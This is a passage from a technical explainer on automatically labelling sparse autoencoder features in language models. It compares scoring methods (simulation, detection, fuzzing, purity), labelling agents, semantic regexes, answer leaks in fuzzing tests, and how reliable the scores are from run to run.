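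If a feature fires often enough to gather activation statistics, those statistics should determine whether it is classified as responding to a token, a token in context or a topic. The output-side projection can then provide a separate label for what the feature promotes. In early layers of an untied model, the input-side projection is the one to check. If the projection's top tokens differ from the tokens on which the feature fires, that suggests context matters.

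## Labels assigned by a language model and tested by prediction

A language model can read the snippets that activate a feature and describe what their varied words have in common, whereas counts and weights can only show which words activate it. The model will often describe a pattern even when there isn't one, so researchers test the label by having a model use it to predict where the feature fires in new text.

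*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 and then scored it. OpenAI's announcement of the work acknowledged that most of the explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all text that fit their explanations and on nothing else, and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations. Some of these errors probably came from the neurons rather than from GPT-4, since no short phrase can describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

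Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features, made the scoring cheaper and released the code as an open library called Delphi.

### From activations to an explanation

The pipeline starts by running a corpus through the model and the SAE and recording where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. In their SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired on this text. Most of these features were not dead, since only 5% never fired when the passages were 1,024 tokens long, the length used to train the SAEs. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired, even with 256-token passages.

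A program then picks snippets on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. They expect this setup to work badly for features that track something over a longer passage, which would need longer snippets and a stronger, more expensive explainer.

The explainer's prompt must also show which tokens activate the feature. Bills and colleagues listed every token on its own line, followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and had GPT-4 complete a sentence beginning "the main thing this neuron does is find". Paulo and colleagues kept the text intact, put delimiters around the tokens that activated the feature, and listed the activations after each snippet.

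They prompt the explainer, usually Llama 3.1 70B, to describe briefly what the marked text has in common, ignoring uninformative snippets and not offering several alternatives. The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer is that they are common idioms with a positive sentiment. Having Llama reason step by step first took much longer and did not noticeably improve the explanations.

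Finally, a scorer receives the explanation and a new set of snippets, only some of which activate the feature, and has to identify the ones that do.

### Strong examples or the whole range

The snippets can come from the feature's strongest activations or from its whole range. Paulo and colleagues give an example in which using only the strongest activations produced a misleadingly narrow explanation, that the feature responds to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The explanation based on a sample of the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The scorer classified 74% of new snippets correctly with the narrower explanation and 93% with the broader one.

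For another feature, the snippets that activated it most strongly were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 89%. When the snippets came from the whole range of activations, the weak ones hid this pattern. The resulting explanation, a vague statement about words near prepositions and articles, scored 54%, close to chance.

Explanations written from a wide sample of snippets do slightly better on average. The median was 74% for snippets sampled at random or evenly from ten bands of activation strength, and 72% for the strongest snippets. This comparison depends on also testing the explanations across the whole range of activation strengths. A researcher who writes and tests explanations using only strong snippets won't see what the explanations miss in weaker ones.

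Since neither method produces the better explanation for every feature, one option is to write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores higher. The chosen explanation then needs to be scored again on new snippets, for the same reason that tuned thresholds need a held-out test set.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

In simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

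$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the true activations on "the bank raised rates" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. A prediction of 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores −0.33, even though its peak is only one token off.

Detection is more forgiving. The scorer reads whole snippets and decides whether each one fits the label. If there are $P$ firing snippets, of which the scorer accepts $TP$, and $N$ silent ones, of which it rejects $TN$, the score is the same balanced accuracy used earlier to choose thresholds:

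$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Balancing matters when the groups differ in size. If a feature fires on 10 snippets and is silent on 90, a scorer that predicts silence for every snippet has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Fuzzing uses the same formula, but each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label. The marks are on the tokens that activate the feature in firing snippets, and on other tokens in silent ones. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) copy the pattern of marks from the firing snippets to the silent ones, so that the scorer can't tell them apart by the number of marks.

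Purity, from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, reverses the roles. In detection, the feature's firing is the correct answer and the scorer tries to predict it. For purity, the scorer's judgement is the correct answer, and the question is how well the feature's activation predicts it. The scorer rates each snippet 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label, and the program discards the 1s. It then ranks the remaining snippets by activation and computes the average precision:

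$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ snippets that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting snippets that appear among those $j$. If three of six snippets fit and they rank first, second and fourth, $p_j$ at those positions is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is their mean, 0.92. If they rank second, fourth and fifth, purity is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.53. When a large sample is ranked at random, purity is about equal to the share of snippets that fit, so purity values are comparable only between samples with similar shares.

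Low purity can mean that a feature responds strongly to something its label omits. Puri and colleagues found many such cases among neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions had high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the sample as a whole.

The measures also disagree for SAE features. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise "is" as a linking verb when it was marked, but linking verbs appear in all kinds of text, so the explanation was little help in choosing snippets. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests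 that a label names the right tokens but omits the context.

Another explanation, for a feature that fires on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer easily distinguished marked addresses from other marked text but could not identify which parts of an address activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection also take much less computing than simulation. Testing one explanation on 100 snippets takes 17,000 input tokens for detection and 20,000 for fuzzing. The more efficient form of simulation takes 105,000 and needs token probabilities that providers of the strongest closed models don't offer. Without them, simulation takes nearly 500,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens, and costs about 30 times as much as detection.

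### Scoring labels for "bank"

A test set for the feature that fires on "bank" only in financial text might contain ten snippets on which it fires, four of them about mortgage rates, and ten on which it doesn't. Of the second ten, six are about money but don't contain "bank", three are about river banks and one is about football.

The label "text about money" is too broad. The scorer accepts all ten firing snippets but also six of the ten silent ones, so the balanced accuracy is (10/10 + 4/10) / 2 = 0.70. The label "banks changing their mortgage rates" is too narrow. The scorer rejects all ten silent snippets but accepts four of the ten firing ones, so the balanced accuracy is again (4/10 + 10/10) / 2 = 0.70.

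The two labels have the same score but need opposite corrections. Reporting the two halves of the score separately shows this. Researchers usually call these halves sensitivity (the share of firing snippets accepted) and specificity (the share of silent snippets rejected).

A test with only 20 snippets is imprecise. Each snippet is worth 0.05, and for a label whose true score is 0.75, the 95% margin of error is about 0.19 either way. Paulo and colleagues compared their methods using 200 snippets per feature, which reduces the margin to about 0.06. The feature fired on 100 of these snippets, ten from each band of activation strength, and was silent on the other 100.

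### Choosing the silent snippets

Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random silent snippet is usually unrelated to the feature. Suppose the ten silent snippets in the "bank" example came from random text and only one was about money. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the harder set.

| Label | Firing snippets accepted | Score with hard silent snippets | Score with random silent snippets |
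|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in its financial sense | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The word "bank" | 10 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Text about money | 10 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Banks changing their mortgage rates | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Testing on random snippets still lowers the narrow label's score but barely lowers the broad one's. It also can't show whether the feature responds to the word "bank" everywhere or only in financial text, because none of the snippets mentions a river bank.

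Paulo and colleagues suggest using similar features to find harder snippets. A program looks for features whose decoder directions are close to the target's, then collects snippets on which one of them fires and the target doesn't. Earlier work found that a significant share of explanations could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

A high score on random snippets means that the label distinguishes text that activates the feature from text in general. That may be enough for someone searching millions of features for anything related to banking. A claim that a feature represents one specific concept requires a high score against similar features, which means that the label also distinguishes the feature from its neighbours.

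Hard snippets can lower the score of a label that most people would consider right. One feature in the *DECODE* study fired on "sta" words but apparently not on "state". Every snippet containing "state" would count against the label "words beginning with 'sta'", and the low score would correctly show that the label is incomplete.

Random snippets are nevertheless standard. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use them in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, alongside snippets on which the feature fires at a range of strengths. They note that automated interpretability scores often don't clearly separate different SAE designs. One reason may be that even a vague label for a poor feature can rule out random text on which the feature doesn't fire.

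When a feature is rare, a scorer can have high balanced accuracy and still produce many false alarms. Suppose a feature fires in one snippet in 1,000, and a scorer using its label accepts 95% of the snippets on which it fires and 5% of the rest. The balanced accuracy is 0.95. In 100,000 snippets, the scorer would accept 95 of the 100 on which the feature fires and 4,995 on which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of the accepted snippets would activate the feature. Using a label to find text therefore requires an estimate of this share at the feature's real frequency.

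### What made explanations score higher

Paulo and colleagues ran the same tests on several SAEs and on the models' own neurons, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. For neurons, they counted only the 32 most active on each token, which makes them sparser and easier to interpret. The table gives median scores.

| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features paired with random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
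| Features of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 16,000-feature SAEs, Gemma-2-9B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 131,000-feature SAEs, Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 262,000-feature SAEs, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

SAE features are clearly easier to explain than neurons, and features of larger SAEs are slightly easier to explain than those of smaller ones. The low scores for mismatched explanations and for the random SAE show that the scorer does not accept every explanation. But the median score of 0.74 against random silent snippets is modest, because the scorer misjudges about a quarter of the test set. The middle half of features ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the median is a poor guide to any one feature.

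Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version as the explainer raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.75. All three models are now old. Showing the explainer 40 snippets instead of 10 raised the score from 0.71 to 0.74, and showing it 60 gave no further improvement.

Some features, like the one in Pythia that promotes " her" and " she", have a simple effect but no clear trigger. A similar feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes words associated with reputation, and its explanation scored only 0.60 on detection. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring. They amplify the feature while the model generates text, then measure how much more probability the scorer assigns to the explanation when given the altered text than when given normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average.

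### Free text, categories and structured expressions

Free-text labels can describe almost any pattern, and a scorer can test them directly. But they are hard to count or compare, because two features with the same pattern can get different labels, such as "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers."

A category chosen from a fixed list is easy to count. *From Input to Output*, a 2026 study of features in Gemma-2-2B, provides an example. A language model read descriptions of what triggers each feature and what the feature promotes, then chose one of three relations between them:

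- "Equivalent" if both sides express the same concept. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- "Shift" if the concepts differ but have a clear link. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Puglia".
- "Break" if the evidence shows no link. One feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

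Of the 215 features with good descriptions of both sides, *From Input to Output* puts 64% under "shift". The prompt has the model check first for a break, then for equivalence, and assign everything else to "shift", so the category includes loose associations, such as a feature that responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting". Two researchers who applied the three categories by hand agreed on 70% of a sample of 40 features, with a kappa of 0.58.

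Prediction tests don't work well for categories. A category like "fires on a concept" doesn't name the concept, so a scorer can't use it to choose between snippets. Categories should instead be tested by their agreement with a reference sample, so it makes sense to store both a category and an explanation for each feature and test them separately.

Boggust and colleagues' semantic regexes combine some advantages of both. They are named after regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search for patterns in text. Boggust and colleagues developed the semantic regex language by surveying thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a component whenever they found a recurring pattern that the existing components could not express.

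| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol bank:]` matches "bank" |
| Lexeme | A word and its grammatical variants | `[:lexeme bank:]` matches "bank", "banks" and "banking" |
| Field | Words related in meaning | `[:field bank:]` matches "lender" and "credit union" |
| Context | Another expression, but only within a given subject | `@{:context finance:}([:symbol bank:])` matches "bank" in financial text |

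An expression can put components in sequence, offer alternatives or include optional parts. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.". The components closely match the trigger categories that human raters use (exact token, word family, concept and wider context), so a program can read a rough category from the expression.

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of free-text labels, one based on Bills and colleagues' prompt and the other on Paulo and colleagues' prompt. They used GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer, and tested 100 features per layer from one SAE family for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B. The table gives mean scores for the smaller Gemma SAEs. Clarity, another of Puri and colleagues' measures, measures how reliably text written from a label activates the feature more than random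 text does, from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation.

| Measure | Free text, Bills and colleagues' prompt | Free text, Paulo and colleagues' prompt | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Semantic regexes came within 0.02 of the better free-text method on clarity for all three SAE families, but scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower on detection and 0.12 to 0.19 lower on purity. Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes perform on a par with free text is therefore fair for clarity but less so for detection and purity.

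Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The regex explainer was given 10 snippets per feature, half as many as the better free-text method. Fuzzing was also harder for the regexes, because the scorer had to accept every marked token and the regex snippets had more tokens marked. The program marked any token above 30% of the feature's maximum activation, instead of 60%. Boggust and colleagues also note that models had to learn the notation from a brief description and sometimes misread it. Most of the purity gap remained with the stronger GPT-4o.

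The regexes are shorter and more consistent than free-text labels. Their median length is 41 characters, compared with 139 for free text from Paulo and colleagues' prompt and 55 for the other method. For one feature, a long explanation about years, times and numeric references became `[:symbol 54:]`. When Boggust and colleagues generated labels repeatedly from different samples of a feature's snippets, the regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% for free text from Paulo and colleagues' prompt and 12.2% for the other method. This consistency makes duplicate features easier to find, although two-thirds of the regexes didn't match.

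The structure also lets researchers compare layers. Boggust and colleagues generated regexes for 1,000 features in each layer and counted their components. Regexes for later layers had more components on average, with fewer lexemes and more fields, which suggests that the features become more complex and abstract. But a long regex doesn't always mean a complex concept, because the explainer sometimes produced a list of alternatives, such as "by", "last", "then" and an open parenthesis, for features that respond to unrelated things. Some of the increase in components could therefore reflect features that are harder to describe for other reasons.

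In a user study, 24 AI practitioners read labels for features of GPT-2 small. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Boggust and colleagues measured the gap between the highest activation on the three phrases and the activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with semantic regexes for 9 of the 12 features.

The regexes often helped by leaving out distracting detail. For example, one feature fires on "expected to", and its free-text explanation added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant took anticipation to be a requirement and wrote a near miss that contained "expected to" without expressing anticipation, but the feature still fired strongly. Other regexes were too terse. Many people given `[:field days of the week:]` wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature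 only weakly because it fires more strongly on days mentioned within full sentences.

Only about six people saw each feature in each format, and Boggust and colleagues chose features for which both labels were accurate. The study therefore supports the claim that people can understand the notation with little training, but not the claim that an average regex is more useful than an average explanation.

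### Agents that test and revise labels

An explainer that writes a label from a single prompt gets no feedback on whether the label is correct. An agent, such as the one built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, can test its label and revise it. Bills and colleagues had already raised their scores by having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples and then revise its explanation based on the activations. Later agents run more kinds of experiments and choose the next one themselves.

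DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, writes three descriptions for each feature: what triggers it, what it promotes and how the two are related. To test the description of what triggers the feature, a language model writes sentences that should activate it and near misses that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first group that activates the feature and the share of the second that does not, so it is low if either share is low.

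To test the second, DAFI amplifies the feature in text where it already fires and records which next tokens become more or less likely. The output score is the share of the total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for any tokens it covers that the feature suppresses. For example, amplifying a cat-related feature might raise the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "litter" by 1, and lower "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. The description "adjectives" covers the same 5 points but also "fierce", so it scores (5 − 2) / 6 = 0.50.

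A language model rates the third description from 1 to 5. If any part fails, DAFI revises it or gathers more evidence, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the change for 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sentences that fire | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| Near misses that stay silent | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| Output score | 0.325 | 0.695 |
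| Score for the relation | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Features that pass every test | 8% | 80% |

Most of the improvement in the pass rate appears to come from the output descriptions, whose first drafts were poor. The trigger descriptions were already fairly good, and revision helped more with near misses than with trigger sentences. This is expected, because a single prompt containing only firing snippets gives the explainer little evidence about when the feature doesn't fire.

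The figures after revision are probably optimistic. DAFI selects its best round using the same scores that the study reports, and it stops once every part passes, so many results are just above the pass mark. Raising the required output score from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the pass rate from 80% to 63%, and requiring 90% instead of 80% on both input tests cuts it to 50%. But fewer than 7% of first drafts pass under either stricter rule, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

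A label that is too narrow can also get a perfect score on the input test, because the language model writes the test sentences from the label. One feature fires on many forms of "in the" across several languages, and "the" dominates its examples on Neuronpedia. DAFI's most specific description mentioned only Italian forms such as "nel" and "nella", yet it got a perfect score on both input tests. Detection on ordinary text would have exposed the problem, because the scorer would have rejected the English snippets.

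The extra experiments can reveal patterns that stored examples don't. DAFI ran nearly the entire vocabulary through Gemma-2-2B, one token at a time, and found that none of the 255,994 tokens activated one particular feature. When it put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to positive qualities after "despite", which neither single-token tests nor weights could easily show.

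DAFI saves notes on successful revisions and uses them when it works on later features. After it worked through 120 features, its pass rate on 50 others rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4.

A second study, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, found no overall gain from using an agent. They first checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven did not properly capture the feature's range, seven described the input of a feature that mainly affects the model's output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then built an agent that could examine weaker activations, write near misses and amplify features, and compared it with Delphi on 27 features, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both. The agent averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a third test based on text similarity, while Delphi averaged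 83.8%.

The agent corrected some individual mistakes. Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. The agent rarely amplified features, however, because describing a feature's effect on output did not improve an explanation's score. On one feature, it reworded its explanation 45 times to gain two percentage points, without running new experiments. A simple script scored higher than both the agent and Delphi by trying several ways of writing an explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one.

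The two studies are compatible because they scored different things. DAFI gained most on output effects and near misses, which its tests covered directly. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested how well a scorer could predict firing, and a single prompt already did well by that measure.

Their agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling one 24,576-feature layer of GPT-2 small would cost about $9,600 to $42,000. Most projects would do better to label every feature with one prompt and use the agent only for features that score badly or whose effect on the output matters.

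## Checking that a score reflects the label

A label can get a high predictive score for reasons that have little to do with the label. The test may contain clues to the answers, or the score may depend on which snippets the program picked. Researchers have developed checks for both problems, and some of these checks need no further calls to a language model.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

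In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit an explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well a program could do this without using the explanation or the text. The test items came from 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, for 500 random features of an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 snippets on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't. A program that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

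The answers leak out through the way the test code places the marks:

1. In a firing snippet, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that snippet.
2. It counts all the active tokens in the firing snippets, including the weak ones, and rounds the average per snippet up to a whole number, $n$.
3. In every silent snippet, it marks exactly $n$ tokens. It resets its random number generator each time, so the marks fall in the same places.

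Suppose a feature activates at 10 on "mortgage", 2 on "rates" and 1 on "rose" in every firing snippet. Only "mortgage" reaches the 30% threshold, so each firing snippet has one mark. But three tokens are active, so $n$ is 3 and each silent snippet has three marks. Anyone who notices this difference can get every item right by counting marks. In the stored runs, firing snippets had 1.9 marks on average and silent ones had 3.6.

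The program needed $n$, which a scorer doesn't see. A second rule, which doesn't need $n$, answers "yes" whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data and then tested it on 500 other features, where it scored 0.902 against the language models' 0.844. On Gemma-2-2B, the rule that uses $n$ clearly outscored the language models. The rule without $n$ scored 0.837 against their 0.794, but with only 27 runs that difference is too small to be conclusive.

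Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the items in every run, which is good evidence that it is right.

Other tests leak information about the answers through the position of tokens or the order of sequences. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so in 91% of the snippets where the feature fires, its activation peaks on the ninth token. OpenAI's test sets for GPT-2 XL neurons list the five strongest sequences first. The table compares rules that use only position or order with language models on the same kind of test. Fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and simulation scores are correlations.

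| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the number of marks isn't $n$ | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | "Yes" if the number of marks isn't $n$ | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 small | Predict a peak on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.386 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict firing throughout the first five sequences | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

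GPT-4 did not receive the order of the sequences, so the last row shows what could be inferred from the data, not what GPT-4 used. The current version of Delphi has the same problem. Chen's reconstruction of its sampling procedure marked the same position in every silent snippet but in only 4.3% of firing ones, and a rule that checked only that position scored 0.978.

In detection, the snippets have no marks, so the rules about marks don't apply. This is a reason to prefer detection when the test code is unfamiliar.

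### Matched marks and shuffled explanations

A rule that uses only the marks can't exceed a limit set by how different the marks are in the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if firing and silent snippets have the same distribution of marks and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. If 80% of firing snippets have one mark, 20% have three, and all silent snippets have three, TV for the number of marks is 0.8. A rule that uses only the number of marks can then score at most 0.90.

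The problem can be fixed by copying the marks of a firing snippet onto each silent one, which makes TV zero. When Chen did this for the 500 features, the score of the rule that counts marks fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance level. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored scores, scored 0.861 with the original marks and almost the same with the copied ones, a difference of −0.001. Llama had therefore probably not been counting marks.

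A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different cue. It accepted firing snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate dropped by only 4 points on the same snippets, which suggests that they weren't just harder to judge.

A score of 0.838 isn't evidence of a good explanation, because a rule with no access to the explanation scores 0.969. Someone looking at the score alone couldn't tell which method had produced it. This doesn't mean the stored scores are fake.

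Shuffling the explanations provides more direct evidence. The scorer repeats the test after each feature is given another feature's explanation, and its score should fall sharply if it depends on the explanations. Chen combined this with cleaner test data, using 64-token passages cut so that the peak could fall anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

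Paulo and colleagues used the same kind of control when they tested random explanations, which scored near chance. Chen proposes two requirements. The score with the right explanation should beat the best rule that ignores explanations, and the score with a shuffled explanation should not. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first requirement, even if they would pass the second.

For simulation, it also helps to separate two skills. A simulator can earn credit by predicting which passages activate the feature or by predicting which tokens within a passage do. The overall correlation splits exactly into these parts:

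$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)} + r_b\sqrt{b\,\hat b}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, and $r_b is the same correlation for passage averages. $b$ is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat b$ is that share for the predictions. A simulator that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most $\sqrt{b}$. For OpenAI's neurons this limit averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's overall score of 0.160, so that score does not prove that GPT-4 can predict differences between tokens within a passage. On the cleaner passages, the within-passage term contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331.

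Recomputing activations for such a test with GPT-2's SAE requires the beginning-of-text marker. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

### Whether the leak changes comparisons

Many papers use these scores only to compare SAEs or explainers. A leak that raised every score equally would do no harm there.

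Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on the centred snippets and on the cleaner passages. The rank correlation was 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the leak had reordered the features. This is only weak evidence that the order was unaffected, because it is unclear how well the test would detect a real reordering. Chen tried to check this by planting a similar cue in other passages, but the cue raised the scores and hardly changed the ranking.

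The other comparison was between Paulo and colleagues' two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, where the larger one scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing. The rule that counts marks does slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed it would have narrowed the published gap. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, the rerun didn't reproduce the original result. The larger SAE scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower with either set of marks, and the uncertainty range included zero.

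Chen has shown that the level of a fuzzing score is weak evidence about the explanation, but not that any published ordering is wrong. Passage length mattered more than centring. Jev averaged about 0.47 on 17-token passages and 0.38 on 64-token passages built around the same firings. Scores from papers that used different lengths aren't comparable, even if neither test leaks.

### Repeating the measurement

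A score can depend on the explanation and still vary from one run to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the process at a time. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, with about 250 features in most experiments. They tried four corpora, five random draws of snippets, two language models for writing the explanation and three paraphrases of the explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

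Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If each feature gets the same score every time, the ICC is 1. If a feature's scores vary as much as scores picked from different features, it is 0. For $k$ random draws, the usual estimate is

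$$\frac{M_b - M_w}{M_b + (k-1)\,M_w}$$

where $M_b$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and $M_w$ is the average variance of each feature's own scores. The estimate can be negative if a feature differs more from itself than from other features. The table shows three features and two possible outcomes of a second draw.

| | First draw | Second draw, stable | Second draw, unstable |
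|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Feature B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Feature C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ICC with first draw | | 0.92 | −0.75 |

The averages are the same in both cases, so reporting only averages would hide the difference. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. The next table gives the results of van der Ben and colleagues, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

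| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of snippets | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable measure overall, mainly because it changed little when the explainer or wording changed. But no measure was reliable across draws, and simulation and purity had essentially no reliability. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations, so comparing them would not have revealed that the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

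Unstable scores matter most to people who pick out the best features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as little as two random sets of ten would. With about 240 features, two such random sets would share 0.4 features on average.

Some of this instability probably comes from small tests. Detection used ten firing snippets and ten silent ones, so one changed verdict moves the score by about 0.05. Pythia features differed from each other by about the same amount (the standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.06 within each draw), which leaves little for a reliable ranking to pick up. A larger test would help. So would averaging over draws, which for $m$ draws raises the reliability from ICC to

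$$\frac{m \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

if the errors are independent. Starting from the Pythia results, it would take 6 draws to reach 0.75 with fuzzing and 14 with detection. No practical number would be enough for simulation.

The simulation result needs more caution than the others. With the published prompt, Gemini predicts one number per text, whereas the method that Bills and colleagues introduced predicts one per token. The average score over all Pythia features also varied from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Ordinary sampling noise in individual features can't explain a difference that large in an average over more than 200 of them, which suggests that something about each draw shifted most of them together. These results don't establish that simulation over tokens is equally unreliable.

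Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with that of SAE architecture. Architecture accounted for 3% or less of the variation they analysed, except for detection on Apertus, where they report 15% in their table and 11% in their text. The draw accounted for about half the variation in simulation scores and over 60% in purity. For detection, the corpus accounted for about half or more.

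This is strong evidence against comparing scores from papers that used different procedures. It is weaker evidence against comparing two SAEs within one paper, because many of the disturbances cancel out when both go through the same procedure. Some of the variation is also not error, since a feature for computer code ought to behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two general collections that consist largely of web text, and differences in the text are a weaker explanation there.

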